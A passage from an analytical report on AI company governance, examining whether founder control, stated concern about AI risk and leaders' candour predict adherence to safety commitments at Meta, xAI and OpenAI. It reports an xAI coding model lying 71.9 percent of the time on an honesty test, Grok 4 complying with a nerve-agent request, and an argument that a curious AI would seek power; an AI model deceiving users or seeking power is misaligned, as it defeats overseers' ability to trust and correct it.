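| Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg, with 60.8% of Meta's votes | Meta's board, but Zuckerberg could replace the directors |
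| Musk | Musk, through his Class B shares and his 82.3% of all votes | Only Musk, as the majority Class B shareholder |
| Hassabis | Page and Brin, if they vote together | Pichai or Alphabet's board |
| Altman | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that appoints all the company's directors | The company's board, whose members the foundation can replace |
| Amodei | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of Anthropic's board | Anthropic's board |

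The OpenAI Foundation may be less of an outside check than the table suggests. It got these powers in an October 2025 restructuring, when Altman and most of its other directors also sat on the company's board. Legal power can also fail in practice, as it did when OpenAI's previous board dismissed Altman and then took him back.

A company can lack internal checks even when no controlling founder runs it. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release independently of the executives.

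### Meta ends fact-checking in America

On 7 January 2025, Zuckerberg announced in a video that Meta would stop paying outside organisations to check facts on its platforms in the United States. Users would add notes to misleading posts instead, as users of Musk's social network X already did. Meta also loosened its rules on hateful conduct. It had begun the fact-checking programme in December 2016, and it shut down the American part three months after the announcement.

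Zuckerberg made the decision with a small circle of colleagues in about six weeks, according to The New York Times. Meta normally consults employees and outside groups before such a change, but this time even people on its policy teams were surprised, as were the fact-checkers. The Oversight Board, a panel that Meta created to review its content decisions, said Meta had announced the changes hastily, according to Anti-Defamation League and JLens' *Proxy Memorandum* (2026). (The two groups were asking shareholders to demand a report on hate on Meta's platforms, so they had a reason to stress this.)

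Ending the programme did not breach an AI safety commitment, because it had nothing to do with how Meta tests or releases AI systems. Meta had not promised to pay fact-checkers indefinitely either. The nearest thing to a breach would be a procedural one, if Meta did not assess beforehand how the change would affect people's rights. Meta says its human rights policy follows United Nations principles, which expect companies to assess major changes in this way. The Oversight Board noted that Meta had published nothing to show whether it had done so.

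Any chief executive with a compliant board could have made the decision without dual-class shares. The political incentives were strong, since Donald Trump was about to return to office and had long accused Meta of censoring conservatives. McDonald's, which has no controlling founder, cut back its diversity policies the day before Zuckerberg's announcement. The small number of people Zuckerberg consulted seems more particular to him. A chief executive whom shareholders could remove might have wanted more support before making such a divisive change.

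### Meta keeps its strongest models closed

In a July 2024 letter, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta was committed to open-source AI. By then, anyone could download the weights of several generations of Meta's Llama models. A year later, he wrote in a memo on personal superintelligence that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, then its most capable model, without making the weights public.

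This reversal took 21 months, far longer than the decision to end fact-checking, and more people seem to have shaped it. In July 2025, The New York Times reported that leaders of Meta's new superintelligence laboratory, including Alexandr Wang, were discussing a move to closed models. The discussions were preliminary, and any change would need Zuckerberg's approval. LeCun, Meta's best-known supporter of openness, then left the company. There is no sign that Meta consulted the outside developers who had built products on Llama.

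Zuckerberg never promised to publish every model's weights, so Meta changed a policy but did not break a release commitment when it withheld the weights of Muse Spark. In an April 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said Meta would stop publishing weights if a model's abilities made publication irresponsible. Developers who had relied on his enthusiasm for publishing weights could still reasonably feel misled.

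The reasons for the change are less clear. Commercial incentives alone might explain it, since Meta was spending heavily on AI and access to closed models is easier to sell. Whatever the motive, Meta moved towards the caution about releasing weights that the Future of Life Institute had urged.

### Research on dual-class companies

Critics of dual-class shares worry about the gap between a founder's votes and ownership. If a founder with 60 percent of the votes and 15 percent of the shares wastes a dollar of the company's money, the founder loses 15 cents, and the other shareholders lose 85 cents and can't vote the founder out.

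Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie tested this worry on American companies in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (2009). At companies with a wider gap between insiders' votes and their ownership, chief executives earned more and their acquisitions destroyed shareholder value more often. Investors also placed a lower value on the cash these companies held, presumably because they expected insiders to spend some of it badly.

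These findings are about harm to shareholders, not to the public. A founder who held back a dangerous model for a year might lower the share price and look like a bad manager by this measure. The research therefore gives some reason to think unchecked founders serve themselves, but it can't show whether they break safety commitments.

The size of the gap between founders' voting power and their ownership also doesn't match the AI Safety Index's grades. Zuckerberg's share of the votes exceeds his ownership by about 47 percentage points. According to The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026), Musk owned about 42 percent of SpaceX in April, so his gap is roughly 40 points. Page and Brin had 52 percent of Alphabet's votes with less than 11 percent of its shares, according to a shareholder proposal in PRI's *Give Each Share an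 Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. Their gap is about as large as Musk's, but Google DeepMind scored three times as high as xAI.

Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel, a law professor at Tel Aviv University, accept that a founder's control may be valuable when a company goes public. But in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), they argued that its benefits tend to fade and its drawbacks to grow, because markets change and founders age. They proposed that dual-class structures expire after a fixed period, such as ten years, unless the other shareholders vote to extend them.

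Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026) point out in *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX’s Governance* that Musk is 54, and even his admirers can't be sure he will still be a fitting leader of SpaceX at 74 or 84. If he died, control would presumably pass to his heirs or to the managers of his trusts, and SpaceX's prospectus does not name them. Musk can also decide how much time he gives the company. At Tesla, he spent long periods away while he bought Twitter and later led DOGE, the federal cost-cutting effort. A safety commitment that depends on one founder's convictions could lapse for any of these reasons, even if the founder never changed his mind about AI risk.

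Defenders of dual-class shares argue that control protects a company's long-term aims from impatient investors. Page and Brin made this case when Google went public in 2004. In *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016), the law professors Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani argued that founders need secure control to pursue ideas whose value investors can't yet see. Meta's board likewise says that its share structure lets directors and managers focus on the long term.

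Their argument fits AI safety quite well. Delaying a model costs money immediately, while the benefit is avoiding a disaster that might never have happened. A chief executive who fears dismissal therefore has a strong reason to release the model anyway. A founder who can't be dismissed has more freedom to wait, though this is useful only if the founder wants to be careful. Zuckerberg's delay of the Muse agent is a modest example of a founder using that freedom.

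Financial evidence partly supports both sides. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found that dual-class companies were worth more than similar companies when they went public, but the advantage faded over the following years. If the value of a founder's judgement also fades over time, the case for founder control is stronger at SpaceX, which went public in June 2026, than at Meta, which went public in 2012.

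Concentrated control may also make a company's conduct more extreme without making it better or worse on average. Renée Adams, Heitor Almeida and Daniel Ferreira found in 2005 that share returns varied more at companies with more powerful chief executives. One person can act on an unusual opinion, while a group that must agree tends to compromise. Meta's reversals are consistent with this, since one pleased many people who disagreed with Meta's critics and the other gave some safety critics what they had asked for.

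### Whether control predicts poor grades

Musk and Zuckerberg, the two founders with voting control, led the two lowest-graded of the five companies in July 2026. Chance alone would produce this result one time in ten, because five companies form ten possible pairs.

Even that figure slightly overstates the evidence. There were good arguments in advance that control could make a company more careful, so a researcher might have been just as impressed if the two controlled companies had come top. Counting both possibilities raises the probability to one in five. The earlier editions had the same bottom two, but they are not separate tests, because a company that keeps the same habits tends to get similar grades each time.

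This comparison also can't distinguish control from stated concern as an explanation for the grades, because both traits divide the five companies in the same way. The three leaders without voting control, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis, are also the only three who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Meta and xAI may also do badly partly because they run social networks, where users can spread harmful AI-generated images quickly. Their grades for current harms were a D- and an F, the lowest of the five.

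The index may penalise founder control directly. One of its four governance indicators covers company structure and mandate, so reviewers could lower a grade because one person holds too much power. Such a penalty wouldn't explain the whole pattern, since the five companies rank in the same order without the governance grades.

Including companies beyond the five weakens the pattern somewhat. DeepSeek, which Liang Wenfeng founded and by most accounts controls, ranked eighth of the nine companies in the index. If no single person controls any of the other six, the three controlled companies ranked fourth, seventh and eighth. Three of the nine companies picked at random would have an average rank at least that low about one time in five.

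Alphabet is a partial counterexample. Page and Brin can together outvote all other shareholders, but they don't run the company, and Google DeepMind's score was much closer to OpenAI's than to Meta's. Perhaps founder control is a problem only when the founder is also chief executive, or when one founder can act without another's agreement. Google DeepMind still ranked below both companies without dual-class founders, which could be read as weak support for the case against founder control, but it ranked above OpenAI in the first edition of the index.

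The retreat from pause pledges is weaker evidence than the grades that founder control predicts whether companies keep their safety commitments. Of the four companies that weakened their pledges, only Meta had a chief executive with a majority of the votes. Voting control may let a founder reverse a policy faster and with less consultation, but the other three companies weakened their pledges without it.

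## Strong concern with full control: Musk and xAI

Musk is the hardest case for the view that concern predicts adherence to safety commitments. He has warned about AI since 2014, and nobody at xAI had the power to stop him from acting on his warnings. If concern and control were enough, xAI should have one of the best records of the five companies. Instead, it missed its own deadline for a safety framework. Within a week of publishing one, it released a model that failed one of the framework's tests.

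### What Musk means by safety

When Musk introduced xAI in July 2023, he planned to make AI safe by training a model to be "maximally curious" and "maximally truth-seeking" (Fortune, 2023). He argued that such a model would favour humanity because it would find a universe with people in it much more interesting than one without them (Information Age, *Elon Musk has launched his own AI company*). He preferred this to programming a moral code into the model, which he thought could have unintended consequences. Entrepreneur quoted him telling his audience that his approach was "the best thing that I can come up with" for AI safety.

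Honesty does matter for safety, because developers can't correct a model that misleads them about what it is doing. The step from curiosity to goodwill is much weaker, because a biologist can find mice fascinating and still dissect them. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* also argues that nobody knows how to make an AI system reliably curious, any more than reliably honest, and that a maximally curious system would have a reason to seize power, since it could then investigate more.

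Musk's theory also changes what counts as a precaution. Most developers regard a model's refusal to answer a dangerous question as a safeguard. Someone who thinks that truth-seeking makes a model safe may think that training it to refuse teaches it to conceal things, and that removing restrictions makes it safer. Former employees described something like this to The Verge, and one said that Musk pushed to make Grok less restricted and regarded safety measures as censorship, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. This is one employee's reading of Musk's motives, but it fits what Musk said in 2023.

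The theory can also make testing before release seem less important. In its August 2025 framework, xAI (2025) described the public's use of Grok on X as a way to find risks and respond to them quickly. Millions of users will find failures that a laboratory misses, but only after release, and somebody who wants help with a weapon is unlikely to ask for it in a public post. xAI acknowledged in the same document that most people use AI in private, where outsiders have little chance of noticing abuse.

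Grok has also fallen short of Musk's own standard. In February 2025, it blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI's chief engineer blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). That July, users noticed that Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI said the model had been trying to align itself with the company, and it changed the model's instructions.

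### Breaches, late deliveries and other harms

| Date | Event | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | xAI signs the Seoul commitments | New commitment |
| 10 February 2025 | xAI publishes a draft framework | On time but incomplete |
| May 2025 | xAI misses its own deadline for an updated version | Late delivery |
| July 2025 | xAI releases Grok 4 without a model card | Late delivery, arguably a breach |
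| 20 August 2025 | xAI publishes a full framework and its first model card | Commitment met late |
| Late August 2025 | xAI releases Grok Code Fast 1 despite a failed honesty test | Breach |
| Early 2026 | Users make sexualised images of real people with Grok | Mostly harm outside any commitment |
| 30 June 2026 | xAI's new framework omits the numerical limits | Rollback, alongside a new pause clause |

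The Seoul signatories promised to publish a framework before the Paris summit and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). xAI (2025) produced its draft in time for the summit, but most of the thresholds were placeholders, such as "X% (e.g. 50%)". The draft also applied only to future models "not currently in development". xAI later disclosed that it had begun training Grok 4, its next major model, around September 2024, so the draft did not cover it.

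The Midas Project, a group that tracks companies' safety promises, listed xAI among the signatories that had not met every part of the Seoul pledge (Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025)). Meta was on the same list, so the incomplete draft does little to distinguish xAI.

xAI wrote in the draft that it planned to release an updated version within three months, and xAI (2025) repeated this when it reissued the draft on 20 February. The update came on 20 August, three months late even by the second date. A plan is weaker than a promise, and a delay of three months might have mattered little if xAI had not released Grok 4 in the meantime.

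xAI had not signed the White House commitment on public reporting, but the Seoul text contains a similar one. Its signatories affirmed that they would publicly report their models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out. The text sets no deadline, and xAI published a model card for Grok 4 about six weeks after the launch, so late delivery is probably the fairest label. The case for a breach is stronger for Grok 2 and Grok 3, which xAI had released since Seoul without any model card.

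Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities before release, but he gave no results. The safeguards were apparently inadequate, even if the testing was sound. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports that Grok 4 had no meaningful guardrails at launch. After xAI published a model card claiming that Grok 4 refused almost all harmful requests, the model still complied with a direct request for help making the nerve agent sarin, though it stopped doing so soon afterwards.

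The clearest breach was of the August framework's limit on dishonesty. xAI's criterion for deploying a model was that it lie less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to a question asked neutrally and asked under pressure to lie. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant for a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the model says yes but admits when asked neutrally that there are none, it has lied. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated six days after the framework, reported that the model lied 71.9 percent of the time.

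xAI's defence was that Grok Code Fast 1 is a coding model and that few people would use it as a general assistant. But the framework made no exception for coding models, and xAI acknowledged in the card that people could use this one for general chat. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, argues that the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater when a model carries out tasks by itself. xAI could have made a better defence from another clause in the framework, which allowed that the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks shown by a particular benchmark. It didn't mention this clause in the card, and a clause that broad could excuse almost any result.

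The breach probably did not create much danger. A model that lies because a user told it to play a salesman isn't necessarily pursuing its own goals, and a model that was secretly doing so might still behave well on the test. But the result should have alarmed Musk, because he bases his approach to safety on honesty. xAI suggested that part of the cause may have been its training, which had taught the model to answer every query that didn't show clear intent to do something prohibited. If so, training the model to refuse less, as Musk wanted, also made it less honest.

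The sexualised images of early 2026 did far more visible harm, but most of that harm fell outside xAI's safety commitments, which covered catastrophes such as biological weapons and major cyberattacks. On 22 January, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable" after tests of its app, website and X account, and criticised its age checks and content moderation. The images of minors came closer to a breach, because xAI had said publicly that its safety policy prohibited child sexual abuse material, although this was not quite a promise that its safeguards would work. The scandal also showed the main weakness of relying on public scrutiny to find risks. By the time people on X could see what Grok was doing, it had already harmed the people in the images.

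### Who was responsible for safety

On 10 February 2026 Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led research and safety at xAI, announced that he was leaving. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reports that half of the founding team had now left. Musk said that some of the recent departures were part of a reorganisation to "improve speed of execution". Former employees gave The Verge a different account. One said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", and MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026) quotes a source who called safety "a dead org".

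Musk replied that "everyone's job is safety". He said that Tesla and SpaceX have no safety team either, yet make the safest cars and rockets. He has a point that a company can look careful because it has a separate safety department, while its engineers ignore that department's advice. But in the United States, regulators can order recalls of unsafe cars and rocket launches need a license, whereas no regulator had to approve Grok. Making everyone responsible also doesn't settle who can stop a release. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that xAI had no defined decision-maker and no advisory, audit or oversight body.

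The former employees were anonymous and may have been bitter. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, but they had no survey answers from xAI. Still, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* had reported only a few safety staff in the summer of 2025, months before the departures. The sources agree that the team was small and differ mainly on whether that was a problem.

### Since the merger with SpaceX

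xAI's paperwork has become more regular since it merged with SpaceX in February 2026. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), published in April, covers malicious use and loss of control, and includes tests of weapons knowledge, hacking and harmful manipulation. A new framework took effect on 30 June, too late to affect the institute's latest grades.

Unlike its predecessors, that framework includes what amounts to a pause clause, a promise that xAI "will only proceed" with developing or releasing a model if it finds the risks acceptable (xAI, 2026). But it drops the limit on dishonesty and the limit of one answer in twenty to restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Anyone could compare a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent with the old limit of 50 percent, but outsiders can't easily check whether xAI was right to call a risk acceptable.

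The law may have influenced both changes. Under California's Senate Bill 53, a company can face a penalty of up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, so it has a reason to avoid numerical limits it might not meet. However, xAI (2025) kept both limits in the version it wrote for that law in December 2025. Much of the new framework's language comes from the European Union's code of practice, and xAI may have replaced the numbers simply because it was adopting the code's approach.

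Going public has brought xAI more outside critics, but none of them has power over Musk, who kept a large majority of the votes. WIRED reported that before the share offering, several safety groups argued in a letter that xAI's poor safety record could complicate how investors viewed the combined company.

### Musk's bid to control OpenAI

Musk had sought control of an AI company before. He co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, and in 2017 its founders discussed adding a for-profit company. By OpenAI's account, Musk wanted to own a majority of the shares, control the board initially and be chief executive. He told two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, that his control would diminish quickly as the board grew. That September, they wrote to him that the arrangement could give him absolute control over artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people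 can. They reminded him that OpenAI was supposed to prevent an AI dictatorship. The talks failed, and Musk left the board in 2018.

Musk later sued OpenAI, and at the 2026 trial his opponents used the episode against him. They had an interest in showing that he had wanted OpenAI for himself, so their testimony deserves some caution. The 2017 letter is better evidence because Sutskever and Brockman wrote it years before the lawsuit, though they were negotiating against him at the time.

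Musk seems to have feared someone else controlling powerful AI more than he feared concentrated control itself. A leader who thinks this way can sincerely regard his own authority as a safety measure. He would have little reason to create a body at xAI that could overrule him.

### Four explanations

Musk may be insincere. His endorsement of Amodei's essay in September 2026 didn't commit xAI to anything specific, and the company dates its founding to March 2023, the month he signed the pause letter. But he had been warning about AI for almost a decade by then, including years when he had no AI company to promote. According to Tesmanian, a Musk fan site, he also said that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic. And a leader who was only pretending to care would probably have taken easy steps to make the company look responsible, such as publishing a model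 card for Grok 4 on time, which xAI didn't do.

Musk's different idea of safety explains more, including Grok's looser restrictions, xAI's reliance on public scrutiny and its choice of an honesty test as the main check on loss of control. It doesn't explain why xAI missed its deadline. Nor does it explain why xAI released a model that failed the honesty test, since someone who thought truth-seeking kept people safe should have been more worried by that result than anyone else.

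xAI's late entry helps to explain its haste. OpenAI had a lead of more than seven years when Musk declared xAI "definitely in competition" with it (McBride and Metz (2023), in *Elon Musk asks why there’s no ‘massive evidence of aliens’*). Former employees complained that xAI had failed to catch up. A company that far behind might well neglect reports and safety staff. But Anthropic, founded only two years before xAI, also had to catch up with OpenAI, and it has the best grades of the five companies.

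The lack of anyone at xAI able to object can explain why nothing stopped Musk from reducing restrictions, but not why he wanted to. A strong safety board could have held back Grok Code Fast 1 until it passed the test or xAI publicly changed the limit. Without one, a mistaken theory of safety and a rush to catch up could both affect the product unchecked. Together, these three explanations fit the record better than insincerity does, although nobody outside the company can rule insincerity out.

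If they are right, scoring Musk as highly concerned was accurate but not very informative. A forecaster in 2023 would have needed to know what he thought would make AI safe and who could tell him he was wrong.

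## Candour as a leadership trait: Altman and OpenAI

Nobody at xAI could overrule Musk, but OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman, and in November 2023 they did. They said he had not been candid with them, and three of them later gave evidence about this in court. A board can have full legal power over a chief executive and still be unable to use it effectively if it doesn't know what the company is doing. Altman's case suggests that whether safety commitments are kept may depend less on what leaders believe than on what they tell other people.

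### Why candour might predict adherence

Candour means telling the people who oversee you what they need to know, early enough for them to act on it. These people are mainly the company's directors, but they also include internal safety bodies and outsiders who check the company's public promises. A chief executive can lack candour without saying anything false, for example by not mentioning that a model skipped its safety review.

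Most safety commitments need several people to work. One person tests a model, another compares the results with the company's safety framework, and a third decides whether to release it. A leader's beliefs directly affect only the leader's own decisions, while a leader's candour affects whether everyone else can do their part. If a safety body stops nine in ten of the dangerous releases it reviews, but the leader lets it review only half of them, it stops 45 percent of all dangerous releases, however much the leader worries about catastrophe.

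Candour may also be easier to judge in advance than belief. Altman's statements about AI risk have changed a good deal over the years, which makes it hard to tell from them what he believes. But a leader who misleads colleagues about budgets or promotions probably does it many times before a dangerous model is ready for release, and those colleagues will remember it.

Candour doesn't guarantee that a leader will keep a promise, since promises can be broken openly. It also matters less where the overseers have no power. Musk could have told xAI's directors everything, and they still couldn't have stopped him. But withholding information can protect a leader who lacks a majority of the votes, because directors with the power to dismiss a chief executive won't use it over something they never hear about.

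The main difficulty is comparing leaders, because a ranking of the five by candour would mostly reflect which of them had been through a lawsuit. Outsiders know a lot about Altman's candour because his board dismissed him over it and Musk sued him. Amodei and Hassabis have no comparable public record, and their former colleagues might or might not say similar things about them under oath.

### What the board and its lawyers found

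When OpenAI announced Altman's dismissal on 17 November 2023, it said that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the directors' work, but it gave no examples.

The directors had relied partly on a report that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and himself a director, wrote at the request of other directors. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 9* (2026), he accused Altman in the report of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment that was bad for developing safe AI. The Straits Times' *Musk’s failed court attack on OpenAI could leave lasting scars* reports that Sutskever had been collecting examples for more than a year.

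Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, had written a milder memo in September 2022 and shared it only with Altman. She complained of "constant panic" that caused chaos, and of a habit of doing everything at once and fast. Her complaint was about haste, which doesn't show a lack of candour. Sutskever's report addresses candour more directly, but he said in a 2025 deposition that much of his material came from Murati, so it isn't independent of her.

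After Altman returned, OpenAI put two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, in charge of a review (OpenAI, 2023), and they chose the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it. The lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings but not the report itself.

Both sides can cite the summary. According to the summary, a breakdown in trust led to the dismissal, the directors' public statement accurately described their reasons, and they acted within their discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal." These findings don't settle whether he misled the board. The directors could have described their reasons accurately and still been mistaken about the facts, and a chief executive's dishonesty doesn't always oblige a board to dismiss him.

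WilmerHale also found that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of OpenAI's work, its finances, or its statements to investors, customers and partners. This is a serious point in Altman's favour, because it suggests that the directors did not dismiss him over a dangerous model. But the list does not include statements to the directors themselves, who may have objected to how little they heard about the products even if they had no objection to any particular one. According to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024), Taylor told reporters that the review had found the old board acted in good faith.

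### The New Yorker investigation

In April 2026 The New Yorker published a long investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Farrow said they had interviewed more than 100 people and reviewed previously undisclosed internal memos, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. The two reporters described the memos as an accumulation of "alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026).

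Sutskever compiled some of these memos and Amodei compiled others. Amodei now runs OpenAI's main rival, so he could benefit from damage to Altman's reputation. But he left OpenAI before founding Anthropic in 2021, so complaints he recorded as an employee would predate the board's dispute with Altman by at least two years, which makes them harder to attribute to that dispute.

Sutskever's report influenced the board's decision, the magazine's article and the later trial, so counting these as three separate findings of dishonesty would exaggerate the evidence.

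### Testimony in Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had abandoned the nonprofit's mission in order to enrich insiders. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026, and Musk's lawyers made Altman's honesty a central issue.

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former director, testified by video that Altman did not give the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 7*, she said she had become used to the board not being informed. Another former director, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, said that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that she also described a culture in which others copied Altman's dishonesty. Murati paused for a long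 time before answering "Not always" when lawyers asked whether Altman had been honest with her by the autumn of 2023.

A fourth witness, Shivon Zilis, who was on the board until 2023, said she had been uneasy about a proposal to buy energy from Helion, a nuclear fusion company. Altman and Brockman both had a financial interest in Helion, but they disclosed it and did not vote on the deal. Her example is therefore better evidence of Altman's judgement than of his candour. Zilis has four children with Musk, which is a reason to treat her testimony cautiously.

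Sworn testimony deserves more weight than a leak because witnesses risk prosecution if they lie. But these witnesses were not neutral. Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats in the dispute, and Murati now runs a competing AI company. Musk's lawyers also chose which former colleagues to call. Still, people with different jobs and interests described much the same conduct.

On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed his claims "as untimely" (Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*). Neither she nor the jury decided whether Altman had been honest. She had also kept the risk of catastrophe out of the case, telling the lawyers that the trial was about breach of charitable trust and not about AI safety (Piedmont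 Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 4*).

### The defence of Altman

Altman testified that he disagreed with the witnesses who had called him dishonest. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). When Musk's lawyer asked if he was completely trustworthy, he replied, "I believe so" (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026). Both denials were general, and when the lawyer asked about former employees' statements, Altman repeatedly said he had not seen their testimony.

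Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, offered more specific support, saying Altman had been honest with him in all their direct dealings. Achiam has been at the company since 2017 and works on deploying advanced AI safely. He was willing to contradict Musk at a staff meeting in 2018, when he told him that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) was unsafe and Musk called him a "jackass". But Achiam also admitted to having held OpenAI equity worth more than $10 million, according to Local News Matters. And his experience is compatible with Murati's account, which was that Altman told different people opposite things.

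Trial documents showed that Altman had invested billions of dollars in companies that worked with OpenAI. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) names Helion, the payments company Stripe and the chip company Cerebras among those in which he has a stake. Taylor, who now chairs OpenAI's board, testified that Altman had been forthright about these conflicts of interest and had sent a note detailing them before the board updated its policy. Altman said that he generally recused himself.

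This is better evidence for Altman than his own denials or Achiam's good opinion, because it describes a specific disclosure to the people overseeing him. But Taylor joined the board only after Altman's return and can't say what the earlier directors heard. He and they may both be right, since Altman may have become more candid after being dismissed for lacking candour. In that case the dismissal did some good, even though it was reversed.

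### Four lapses and who caused them

Altman's candour may not explain how well OpenAI kept its commitments, even if his critics are right about it. Four lapses help test whether it does, although two of them broke no public safety commitment.

| Lapse | On the record | Alleged or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-board review, 2023 | Toner and Murati gave sworn accounts of Altman saying a model did not need review | Whether Altman knew this was untrue |
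| Computing power for alignment, 2023–24 | OpenAI promised 20 percent of what it had secured, then disbanded the team | How much the team received |
| Exit agreements, until May 2024 | They barred criticism and put former employees' equity at risk | Whether Altman knew |
| Deep research, February 2025 | The safety documentation came 23 days after the product | Who decided not to wait for it |

#### The safety-board review

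OpenAI and Microsoft had created a Deployment Safety Board to review potentially risky models before release. Toner testified that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 without this review, and that Altman told the directors it did not need one. Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. When asked if she believed he was telling the truth, she said no, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. Toner and Murati may have been describing the same release.

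This lapse implicates Altman most directly, because it concerns his own words. He may have misunderstood the lawyers, since an updated version of GPT-4 might not have needed a new review. OpenAI was also under commercial pressure, because it launched GPT-4 Turbo at its first developer conference and would not have wanted to delay it. But a deadline could only explain why the company would skip a review, not why its chief executive would misreport legal advice to his chief technology officer.

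Musk's lawyers asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to assume that Altman had released the model without review and lied about it. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, and his opinion isn't evidence of what Altman did. But the principle is sound, because directors can't prevent harm if they learn of a skipped review only when something goes wrong.

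Others also bypassed the safety board. Toner learned, for example, that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without the safety board's approval, and she described the early procedures as rather slapdash. The safety board was an internal arrangement, so bypassing it did not by itself breach any promise to the public.

#### The promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it would dedicate 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over four years. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to that amount. Leike resigned that month and wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Sutskever also left in May, and OpenAI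 disbanded the team shortly afterwards.

The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's computing power later grew tenfold, that share would be 2 percent of the new total. The four years also run until July 2027, so OpenAI could argue that it still has time. But the company has not published how much computing power it has used toward the promise, and it disbanded the team after ten months, which makes it hard to believe that it was on track.

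Commercial pressure is probably the main cause. OpenAI could also use the chips that researchers wanted to serve ChatGPT's paying customers or train its next product. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the company became less focused on research and more focused on commercial products while she was there. As chief executive, Altman could have protected the team's share, so if Fortune's sources were right, he bears some responsibility for not doing so. The company was responsible for the lapse in candour, because it let the public go on believing in the promise.

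#### The exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from ever criticising the company. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned, which for many was most of their wealth. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then reported that his signature was on documents from April 2023 that gave the company broad powers to take equity back.

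Executives sign many documents without reading them closely, so a signature is good evidence that an executive is responsible for a document but weaker evidence that they knew what it said. OpenAI's legal and personnel staff also dealt with the agreements. Competition does little to explain the restriction on criticism, because an ordinary confidentiality agreement would have protected trade secrets without it. OpenAI released most former employees from the restriction within days of the reports.

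The agreements made breaches of safety commitments harder to discover, though they did not themselves breach one. Anyone who had left OpenAI knowing of a broken promise had a large financial reason to say nothing. The public record of OpenAI's conduct before May 2024 may therefore be too favourable.

#### The late system card

On 2 February 2025 OpenAI released deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports. OpenAI published the system card, which described the safety testing, on 25 February. It had signed the White House commitment to report publicly on significant new models, but that commitment set no deadline. It is therefore fairer to call the card late than to call the delay a breach, as with xAI's Grok 4.

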